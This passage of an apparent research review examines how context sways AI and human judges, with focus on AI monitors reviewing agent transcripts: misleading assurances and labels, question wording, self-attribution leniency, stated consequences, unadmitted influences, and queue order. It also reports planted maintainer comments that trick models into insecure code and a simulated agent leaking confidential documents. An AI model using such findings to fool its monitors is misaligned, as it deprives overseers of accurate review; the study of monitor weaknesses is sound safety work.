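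Mazaheri and Mazaheri also explain why a finding that "only the criterion moved" should be interpreted with care. Because d' is the difference between two transformed rates and c is based on their average, the margin of error for d' is twice as large when the rates come from separate sets of cases. An experiment can therefore easily detect a modest shift in the criterion but miss an equally large change in sensitivity. In 13 of their 15 combinations d' rose slightly, so the models may have become slightly better at the task as well as more lenient.

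This can't account for the scan verdicts in Shahriar and colleagues' study, where Claude's criterion changed by 0.95 and its d' by at most 0.02. It matters more for the many experiments in which both changes are small.

### Whether severity or leniency does more harm

Notes claiming failure misled AI judges more than notes claiming success on four of the five kinds of task in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Liu and Gao found the opposite for notes about code. Police officers in Taylor's simulator responded about equally to both kinds of dispatch update. So neither direction is more powerful in general, and the studies differ in several ways that might explain the disagreement:

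| Study | What the context claimed | What the researchers compared it with | Stronger direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | An expert's overall verdict | The judge's own correct verdicts | Severity, except for software repairs |
| Shahriar and colleagues | An automated scan's overall result | A neutral introduction | Depends on wording and model |
| Liu and Gao | A tool's findings about particular operations | True notes about the same operations | Leniency |
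| Chen and colleagues | An assistant's account of checking its own work | No account | Leniency cue backfired |

In the results on scans, whether reassurance or alarm had the larger effect depended on the form of the cue. In five of the models, an explicit verdict of "safe" moved the hit rate by an average of 11.1 points and "vulnerable" by 8.0. When the introduction instead mentioned that the code had passed or failed its security checks, "passed" moved the hit rate by 4.1 points and "did not pass" by 8.0. The functions, models and task were the same in both cases.

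One possible explanation is that specific alarms are easier to check. A reviewer warned about a missing check knows where to look, but one given an expert's opinion that the work is incomplete doesn't. Brown and colleagues suggest something similar for their exception, software repairs, where it may be hard to persuade a judge to disregard the passing tests in the transcripts. They also suspect that the models had seen this well-known set of problems in training. They didn't measure how checkable each task was, and their database tasks are evidence against the first explanation. The judges could inspect the finished database, yet notes claiming failure still misled them more than notes claiming success.

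The amount of work needed to refute a claim might explain both results better, because the more harmful claim in each study took more work to refute. In Brown and colleagues' study, that claim was a severity note that some requirements were unmet. To refute it, a judge has to confirm every requirement, but one failure is enough to refute a note that all of them were met. In Liu and Gao's study, the more harmful claim was the assurance. Refuting an assurance means establishing that a check is absent, while finding a single check refutes an alarm.

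Liu and Gao tested this idea on their own notes with a separate checking step. The refutation rates were nearly equal, at 76 and 79 percent, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the main cause. But DeepSeek-chat refuted every false claim about 48 of the 57 repaired functions and only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones, so difficulty may have played some part. Nobody has run the equivalent test on the expert's notes.

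A model's existing leaning limits how far context can push it. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances on the first set of functions, where it condemned most of them anyway, but its detection rate fell 11 points on another set. Liu and Gao accept that their measure only partly corrects for this limit. The limit can't explain the whole asymmetry, though. DeepSeek-chat cleared 67 percent of the repaired functions when given true notes, so false alarms could have reversed many of those verdicts, but it cleared even more functions when given them.

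The source of a claim probably matters too. Liu and Gao's instructions described the analysis as exact for the function's code, which gave the models a reason to accept its assurances. Chen and colleagues warned their reviewers that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and its assurances backfired. Brown and colleagues found that an expert's accusation had more effect than an automated checker's, but they didn't test the same range of sources with reassuring claims. None of these experiments varied both the source of a claim and whether it was accusing or reassuring.

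Finally, the task itself may make reviewers easier to sway in one direction. Liu and Gao suggest that a request to look for security flaws might make alarms stand out, or that models trained to be agreeable might more readily accept a statement that leaves them less to do, but they tested neither idea. Security work can't be the whole explanation, because the scan verdicts also concerned security and their effect had no consistent direction.

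An experiment could settle the matter by giving the same judges general and specific claims, both alarming and reassuring, from the same sources and about one set of cases with known answers. On present evidence, the label "possible sabotage" and the assurance "the agent checked the retention policy first" could each mislead an AI reviewer of the backup deletion. One search might refute the assurance, if the reviewer ran it, but no single line of the transcript would refute the label.

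## Question wording, attribution, sympathy and stated consequences

An AI judge reviewing the backup deletion might be asked "Did the agent sabotage the backups?" or "Was this an acceptable cleanup?" The choice of question can change the verdict, even though neither question includes a scan result, a score or anyone's opinion. Other details that contain no earlier verdict can also change it, such as whether the deletion is presented as the judge's own action, or what the judge is told will happen to the agent after a guilty verdict.

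### Opposite questions about the same text

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI judges opposite questions, such as whether a comment was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. A judge that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself. The 3,300 test items also covered the truthfulness of answers, the grammar of sentences, and responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to help with something forbidden. The table shows how often the judges contradicted themselves.

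| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% |
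| All 14 judges | 25.1% | 25.4% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 21.3% |

GPT-5-mini did best, at 5.69 percent. Little of that was random, since its answers varied on only 0.8 percent of items when it was asked the same question three times. Jailbreak detection had the highest average, just ahead of truthfulness. The gap was wider among the four OpenAI judges, at 9.8 percent for jailbreak detection and 7.2 percent for truthfulness.

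In one jailbreak case, GPT-5 cleared a response under one question wording and condemned it under another. The response, about stealing from a charity, described setting up a fake charity and asking for donations on social media. GPT-5 answered no when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, because the description was too vague. It also answered no when asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, because the response described a specific tactic.

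When OpenAI's judges contradicted themselves, they more often did so by answering no to both wordings, while the Llama judges more often answered yes to both. The published rates imply that about four-fifths of GPT-5's contradictions were no to both, and about four-fifths of Llama 3.3 70B's were yes to both. The Qwen models were split. Which wording is harsher therefore depends on the judge. A judge that tends to say no would clear the agent more often if asked about sabotage, and condemn it more often if asked whether the cleanup was acceptable.

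Those two questions aren't exact opposites, since a careless deletion could be neither sabotage nor acceptable. Some of the experiment's pairs have a similar problem. A "no" to "is the answer not truthful?" may mean that the answer is truthful or that it isn't, and a response that gives a little guidance doesn't clearly provide or avoid it. The toxicity and grammar questions used clearer opposites and produced fewer contradictions, so the other two columns may overstate how often a judge changed its view of the text. But GPT-5's reasons in the charity case contradict each other, which a misread question can't explain.

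Wording also matters in code review, where the task description swayed AI reviewers more on average than an earlier scan did. But judges can fail to respond to wording that should change their verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges altered definitions of safety and found that most couldn't adapt, so their accuracy under the new definitions dropped sharply.

### A monitor reviewing its own action

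Developers can save money by having an agent monitor itself through a question about risk at the end of the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this setup makes a model judge its own action more leniently. The model rated the action either in a new conversation, where the user presented it, or in a conversation where it appeared as the model's own previous turn. In a third version, the model wrote and rated its work in a single response.

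The researchers used ten models and four main datasets. The first contained repairs to real software, which automated tests could check. For the second, they planted fake comments from a project's maintainers to trick models into writing insecure code, and kept the cases where this worked. The third had 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, half involving scam emails. In the fourth, an agent handling company email could leak confidential documents.

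GPT-5's ratings of its own software repairs show the effect most clearly. In a new conversation, it would rate a working repair above a failed one in about 99 of 100 random pairs. This fell to 92 when the repair appeared as its previous turn and 89 when it wrote and rated the repair in one response. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal spread, its sensitivity (d') fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. Its ratings of failed repairs rose more than its ratings of working ones, so it became both more lenient and worse at telling them apart. The initial 99 is remarkably high for a reviewer reading code, given how badly other models did at recognizing security flaws, so the size of the drop may depend on this set of repairs.

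In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A given model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, another model or nobody. Presenting another model's work as the reviewer's own previous turn often had little effect either. Claude Sonnet 4 still ranked 99 of 100 pairs of GPT-5's repairs correctly when they appeared as its own turns. In the prewritten computer scenarios, however, some models underrated the risk of actions they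 hadn't chosen. With prewritten essays, by contrast, seven of the ten models gave higher average harm ratings when the essays appeared to be their own.

The same model noticed the problem in a new conversation, so a shared blind spot can't explain the main result. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's commitment to their earlier choices, but don't establish what causes it in a model. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer made no consistent difference.

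A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples from other models could miss this weakness. In the backup case, asking the coding agent "How risky was that?" would probably get a lower risk rating than giving the transcript to the same model in a new conversation. But the experiments used short tasks, and the effect might differ at the end of a transcript with hundreds of steps.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

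In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges become more lenient when their verdicts have consequences for the model under review. Three judges rated 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first without a warning and then with each of three warnings, for a planned total of 18,240 judgments. One warning said that low-scoring models faced retraining, another that they faced permanent removal, and the third that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

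Across the two safety benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop in the share of responses it called unsafe. It judged 150 subtly harmful responses to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It called 33.1 percent of them unsafe without a warning and 23.3 percent with the deployment warning, a difference of about 15 responses. On similar responses to prompts from WildGuard, another collection, its rate rose from 34.9 to 37.2 percent with the same warning.

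The average effect was much smaller. The article reports that each combination of judge and warning produced an average drop of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two collections, but averaging its detailed results gives drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the leniency came from HarmBench, where unsafe verdicts fell in 30 of 36 comparisons and rose in 3. On WildGuard, they fell in 16 and rose in 13.

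Gupta and colleagues calculate that so many drops would be very unlikely by chance, but they treat the 72 comparisons as independent and count comparisons with no change as leniency. Each set of three warnings shares one baseline, so a judge that happened to be strict in the baseline run would look lenient in all three comparisons. The evidence is reasonable for some leniency on HarmBench but weak for a general tendency.

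Some leniency could be reasonable when a model faces removal, because a false alarm would then do more harm. Missing a danger is more harmful when a model will be deployed to millions, so the researchers expected a warning about such deployment to make judges stricter. They were surprised that it usually made judges more lenient, and they suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high.

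The surprising leniency is less robust than it looks. On WildGuard, the deployment warning made DeepSeek-R1 stricter on all four types of response, from clearly safe to openly harmful. Extra text about an evaluation could also more simply explain any leniency that all three warnings share. The baseline prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant", while the warnings added a paragraph beginning "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". Without a neutral paragraph of the same length for comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra text from the effect of the stated consequences.

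### A war-crimes appeal before judges and language models

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be convicted only if he had specifically directed his help toward the crimes. For some judges, the defendant was a regretful Croat who later worked for reconciliation, and for others he was an unrepentant Serb who mocked the tribunal. Each judge also received an earlier decision that supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it.

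Judges upheld the conviction at rates that differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that when the researchers gave the case to 91 law students, the students responded to the precedent but not to the defendant.

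In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, running each version 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Defendant and precedent | Federal judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
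| Sympathetic, precedent for reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o followed the precedent, though less strongly than the students, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. The judges' sympathy shows up almost entirely in the first row, and each row contains only about eight judges. The judges also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favored reversal, which is hard to explain except by chance. GPT-4o's 100 decisions show how one model varies from run to run, not how a hundred different decision-makers would vary, so they don't solve the problem of small numbers.

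A larger study makes the human result more credible. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the case to 299 judges from seven countries, including those from the US experiment. They could barely detect an effect of precedent and estimated that the defendant's character had a larger effect. The two versions of the defendant differed in nationality as well as remorse, so "sympathy" may include attitudes toward Serbs and Croats. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant hadn't intended to help with the crimes, although none of the judges gave that reason.

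The newer models were less uniform. Of 14 further runs with various models and settings, 12 produced results closer to the students' than to the judges', and nearly all followed the precedent. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect of sympathy, while Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both settings tested. GPT-4.1 did so at only one of its two settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on the sympathetic defendant at one setting.

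Sympathy affected only models that had read the full case file. The file was too long for GPT-4o, so it read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries removed the subtle cues to sympathy, but they also report that those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The result is probably due to differences between the models or to how they handled a much longer file.

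Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy didn't make it favor the sympathetic defendant, but it did remove the effect of precedent. When the researchers asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which was the opposite of how sympathy affected the human judges.

In a later experiment in the same article, about a car accident, the law influenced most of the language models but sympathy didn't. Neither influenced the 61 human judges. These cases give some reason to think that language models resist a sympathetic portrait better than people do, at least when their role is to apply a legal rule. It's harder to say that the models judged better. Posner and Saran doubt it, because GPT-4o decided like the students, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges.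 But that argument assumes that the judges departed from the precedent because of their experience rather than ordinary bias.

### What the stated reasons leave out

The federal judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their verdicts, along with other legal and policy considerations. They never mentioned the defendant's character, which seems to have influenced the verdicts. GPT-4o's reasons didn't mention sympathy either, but sympathy hadn't affected its decisions, so a reader couldn't have told from the reasons alone which decision-maker was susceptible to it.

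*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compared how much invented labels influenced AI judges with how often the judges admitted that influence. Six AI judges chose the better of two texts and briefly explained why. The researchers gave the texts labels such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped them. If a judge picks the first text 65 percent of the time when it has the newer date and 35 percent when it has the older one, the shift is 30 percentage points. The table gives some of the results for 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories.

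| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Explanations that mention a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or AI author | Stories | 45 points | 1.5% |
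| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

Most judges almost never mentioned labels that had changed many of their choices. Gemma and Qwen3 were exceptions when judging factual answers, but even they mentioned the labels much less when judging stories. In the last row, Qwen3 often mentioned the authors' ethnicity, although it hardly affected the outcome. A judge's mentions are therefore not a reliable guide to what influenced its choices.

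Some of these labels could reasonably affect a verdict. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so preferring the newer one isn't necessarily a mistake. The prompt also asked for a brief account of why the chosen text was better, which encourages a judge to discuss only the text. Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions in all the explanations, including those for choices the labels hadn't changed, so Qwen3's 57 percent isn't the share of label-influenced choices whose explanations mentioned the label. But where choices shifted by 71 points and no explanation mentioned the label, the explanations were almost certainly incomplete. Tapwal (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, calls this kind of problem rationalization bias, in which judges fit both their verdicts and their explanations to cues that aren't evidence.

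Gupta and colleagues make a stronger claim about hidden influence, on weaker evidence. They searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for acknowledgment of the warnings about consequences and report finding none in 4,560 judgments, though their detailed tables account for only about 3,460. They conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But their search included ordinary terms such as "consequence", "production" and "I need to be careful". A model reasoning thousands of times about dangerous requests would surely use one of them, even without referring to the warning. The zero count may mean that the search failed or that the reasoning was missing from the saved text.

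AI judges sometimes admit what swayed them. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, judges often wrote that they were deferring to the expert. People accept an expert's opinion as a respectable reason for a verdict, but not an author's age or the phrasing of a question, and AI judges may have learned from human writing which reasons people give. If an AI judge condemned the backup deletion only because the form asked about sabotage, its explanation would probably cite the 40 missing files and the lack of permission. Both facts would be true, so someone checking the explanation against the transcript would find no error.

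## The other cases in the queue

The rest of the queue is also referral context for the reviewer of the backup deletion. The mix of cases gives reviewers an idea of how common violations are, and their order determines what reviewers have just seen before each case.

### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time searching bags and images that contain no target. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015) adds that when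 targets are rare, people also decide more quickly that none is present.

When targets are rare, people seem to miss more of them because they need more evidence before reporting one, not because they get worse at recognizing them. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 percent of targets when half the displays contained one and 40 percent when a tenth did. False alarms fell from 2 to 0.4 percent. These averages imply that sensitivity (d') barely changed, from about 2.3 to 2.4, while the criterion (c) for reporting a target rose from about 0.9 to 1.45.

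*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion, or the amount of evidence people needed before reporting a target, was 1.8 standard deviations higher. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

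Demanding more evidence is reasonable when targets are rare, as the base-rate calculation showed, unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it clearly is when the target is a bomb. Some misses have less justifiable causes, because people also stop searching sooner and get used to pressing the "absent" key. Either could happen to a reviewer on the fortieth long transcript of the day.

### A widening idea of a violation

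Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 48 students to judge, without feedback, whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening end of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent. These students began to call faces threats when they would have passed them earlier.

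In another of the experiments, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to 4 percent, and those students started rejecting more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people an itch-causing plant described as a remedy for itching.

Base rates can't justify this, because an ambiguous face is less likely to be a threat when threats are rare. But the experiments had no independent right answers. The researchers ranked the faces and proposals by other people's average ratings, so the results show that the students' standards moved without showing which standard was correct.

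Levari and colleagues emphasize that the effect persisted despite warnings, instructions to be consistent and payment for consistency. They tested these remedies only on judgments of whether dots were blue or purple, so a warning might still help someone judging ethics or sabotage. The effect also worked in reverse, with people calling fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became more common.

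Later studies have qualified the finding. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite work in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also cite a 2022 study by Levari, in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category was expanded to include more extreme examples.

Feedback explains much of the conflict with the baggage experiments. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward "absent" was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who received feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Those who received none became slightly more willing to report it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In similar studies of road hazards and cancerous blood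 cells, withholding feedback removed the reluctance but did not reliably make people more willing to report. The widening of concepts is therefore better established for quick judgments of dots and faces than for tasks that resemble professional screening.

Albrecht and Spektor also trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. Unlike Levari's students, the network favored the common category. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that simple learning from a sequence may not be enough to produce the human effect. However, the network received the correct label for every item during training, so it was more like a person who gets feedback, and people who get feedback also favor the common category.

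### Leaning against the last ruling

The order of cases can matter even when the mix stays the same. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, and judges generally take them in the order of filing, so a strong case is no more likely to follow a denial than a grant. After granting asylum, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant it to the next applicant.

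The effect was larger where judges had more room for doubt. It rose to 3.3 points for judges who granted between 20 and 80 percent of comparable applications, when both cases were on the same day and had started the same way (by the applicant's choice or after an arrest). After two grants in a row, these judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials. The overall grant rate was 29 percent.

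For most applicants, the choice of judge mattered far more than the previous case. Over one four-year period in New York, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10 percent of their cases and three granted it in more than 80 percent.

The asylum records don't show which decisions were right, but the same article covers two groups whose mistakes are measurable. In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed applications in random order, and the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Some officers earned the same pay whether or not they were accurate. Among those with moderate approval rates, a tendency to decide the opposite way from the previous application changed up to 9 percent of decisions. Stronger rewards for accuracy reduced the effect.

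Baseball umpires decide whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, and cameras record where it went. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favor the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, the belief that a streak is due to end, as when someone expects tails after three heads. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, confirm that people predicting random draws expect a reversal, and more strongly after longer streaks. But asylum judges also judge each applicant's story, and a story may seem weaker after a very strong one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and Chen, Moskowitz and Shue can't rule it out.

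Eighteenth-century juries showed the opposite pattern, tending to repeat their previous verdict. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *Path dependency in jury decision making*, studied more than 27,000 verdicts at London's Old Bailey, where each jury heard an average of 42 trials. Juries convicted 69 percent of defendants who followed a conviction and 59 percent of those who followed an acquittal. After adjusting for the type of case and differences between juries, the researchers estimate that a guilty verdict raised the chance of another by 6.7 to 14.1 percent. The order of trials looked random in the features they could check, but the clerks may have grouped cases in ways the records don't show.

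The difference may arise because a jury must agree on a verdict and may try to treat similar cases consistently, while an asylum judge rules alone. Both effects were strongest when consecutive cases were similar. A confirmed sabotage case just before the backup deletion is therefore more likely than a password theft to affect how reviewers judge the deletion, though it's unclear from the evidence whether they would judge it more or less harshly.

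### AI judges with a run of verdicts behind them

An AI judge sees other cases only if they share a conversation, which developers sometimes arrange to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect the next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether some code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly split.

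The data come from 84,088 calls to the models. The average shift was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, but a model's usual answer changed in 15.3 percent of the combinations of item, model and history. The figure was 29 percent for code, 11 percent for comments and 6 percent for meals. Random variation explains only part of this, because in most combinations the model had given the same answer every time the item appeared alone.

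Uncertain items moved by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for items on which the model's answers never varied. Histories of 50 answers had no more effect than histories of 5. When Temkit filled the history with trivia questions instead of judgments, the effect on two models reviewing code was much smaller.

Temkit concludes that models move toward the prevailing answer in the conversation, which would be the opposite of what asylum judges do. The direction is much less certain than the existence of an effect. The article defines its score in one way and interprets it in another, and the two readings disagree:

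| Earlier answers | Shift as the article interprets it | Shift according to its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | 11 points toward "no" | 11 points toward "yes" |
| Evenly split | 10 points toward "no" | 10 points toward "yes" |
| Mostly "yes" | 5 points toward "yes" | 5 points toward "yes" |

If the article's interpretation is right, a run of "no" answers had almost the same effect as a balanced history, so most of that shift came from having judged earlier cases, whatever the answers. If the formula's interpretation is right, every history made models more likely to say "yes", and a run of "no" answers had the largest effect, which would resemble the asylum judges' pattern.

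A follow-up test supports the formula, at least for code. With no history, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B began their answers with "Yes" about 13 or 14 percent of the time, and they did so more often after either kind of run. Starting that low, they could not have moved the 30 or 40 points toward "no" that the article's interpretation requires. The comparison isn't decisive, because without earlier answers to imitate, the models may often have started with a word other than "Yes" or "No".

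Temkit also reports that five slanted answers had the same effect wherever they appeared in a history of 50. But the same two models had almost the same average score with balanced histories of that length, so the slanted answers may have had no effect of their own.

Yao and colleagues' experiment with altered past decisions gives better evidence that models follow earlier decisions. The models that were not swayed by the altered decisions are newer than any Temkit tested, so the problem may already be shrinking.

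### What a flagged queue teaches

A reviewer who works only on flagged cases may come to expect about 8 percent of them to be violations, as in the earlier example. That is the right starting estimate for the next flagged case, but it would be out of date as soon as someone changed the monitor's settings.

Expectations also outlast the conditions that produced them. In the skin-lesion study, people who had just completed a block of images with feedback, in which disease was rare, remained more reluctant to report disease in the next block. If a better monitor suddenly raised the share of genuine flags to half, reviewers used to false alarms might keep dismissing flags for a while. Telling them the new rate may not fully correct this, since *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from experience and from instructions affect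 searches differently. An AI judge that reads each case in a new conversation avoids the carryover, but it can't learn the rate from the queue, so it has to be told.

Suppose reviewers of 1,000 flagged cases, 83 of them violations, responded to rarity as the searchers did when targets fell to 10 percent. They would catch 33 violations instead of 48 and condemn about 4 innocent cases instead of 18. They would miss 15 more violations and spare about as many innocent cases, which is a worse result if misses are worse than false alarms.

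Reviewers can learn the true rate of violations only if someone tells them which of their verdicts were right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that screeners would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answer in each case. Without this feedback, reviewers may judge how common violations are from their own verdicts. A reviewer who found violations in 30 of the last 100 cases could come to believe that 30 percent of flags are genuine, even if the true figure is 8 percent.

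The feedback reviewers get is often lopsided, because an appeal can expose a wrongful condemnation but a missed violation may never be discovered. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. Reviewers who hear only about their wrongful condemnations might similarly become too lenient.

Without feedback, the greater risk may be the widening that Levari and colleagues found. Suppose the company improves its agents and real sabotage becomes very rare. Reviewers might begin to call careless cleanups sabotage, so the number of confirmed cases would hardly fall and the improvement would go unnoticed. The monitor's record would also look better than it was, which could lead later reviewers to trust its labels too much. Mixing unflagged cases into the queue might not prevent this, because it would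 make violations even rarer.

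## AI monitoring and alert triage in use

Monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week from the company's own use of AI agents, and people read about 50 of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from Anthropic's reports. Before human review, an automated filter removes apparent false alarms and a language model writes summaries. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on one of the company's reports, describes the reviewers as researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

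About one flagged transcript in 2,000 therefore reaches a person. Because the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring that the company escalated between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 coding-agent runs for review. The two companies' shares aren't directly comparable, since an OpenAI run may be much longer than a transcript at the other company.

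Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, see these small shares as a sign that human oversight is weakening. The shares alone can't establish that, because 50 well-chosen cases might include everything that matters. Suppose 100 of a week's 100,000 flags are serious, and a filter picks 50 flags for people to read. If it picked at random, people would see a serious case about once in 20 weeks. If 20 of its 50 picks were serious, people would see those 20 that week and miss the other 80.

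If 50 is a quota, the filter will send 50 cases even in a week when every agent behaved well, whereas with a fixed threshold it would send fewer. Under a quota, a referral in a quiet week is much weaker evidence of a violation, and the reviewer may not know that the week was quiet.

### What each reader has seen

Anthropic uses two kinds of monitor, according to ai.rud.is. One reads only the agent's output, while the other also reads the prompt the agent was answering. In the backup case, the engineer's request to clear out the server would be visible to the first kind of monitor only if the agent mentioned it. If this monitor flagged the deletion and the next reader saw the request and cleared the agent, the two verdicts wouldn't really conflict, because the second reader had more evidence.

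*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that outside organizations testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's models give their monitors the scope of each exercise, including the permitted targets and actions. Without that scope, a monitor can't tell an unauthorized attack from an assigned one.

The monitors are Claude models, and they often review other Claude models. This is less worrying than it sounds, because in the self-monitoring experiments, models were lenient mostly when they judged an action in the same conversation where they had taken it.

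The person who configures a monitor and the person who reads its output may also understand its labels differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defined sabotage broadly enough to include an agent that inadvertently alters the results of safety research. By August, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company had replaced this category with one about misalignment, which excludes honest mistakes. These definitions were written for risk assessment, and monitors may use different ones. But a monitor that used the February definition could correctly label an accident "sabotage", and a reviewer who knew only the everyday meaning would assume a motive.

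The filter may lean the other way, because its job is to remove false positives. That is close to asking it "Is this a false alarm?", and AI judges have given contradictory answers to opposite versions of the same question. If the filter is also given the monitor's label, that could sway it back toward suspicion, as an expert's note swayed the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment. It's hard to guess which influence would be stronger, and the answer could differ between models.

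A summary can pass on an earlier suspicion without repeating the label. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, describe an AI analyst they built to investigate computer security incidents. It runs forensic tools, and a language model condenses their output into key findings. This model also receives a description of the incident, the question under investigation and the analyst's latest thought. If the output is very long, the model summarizes the first part and uses that summary when reading the next.

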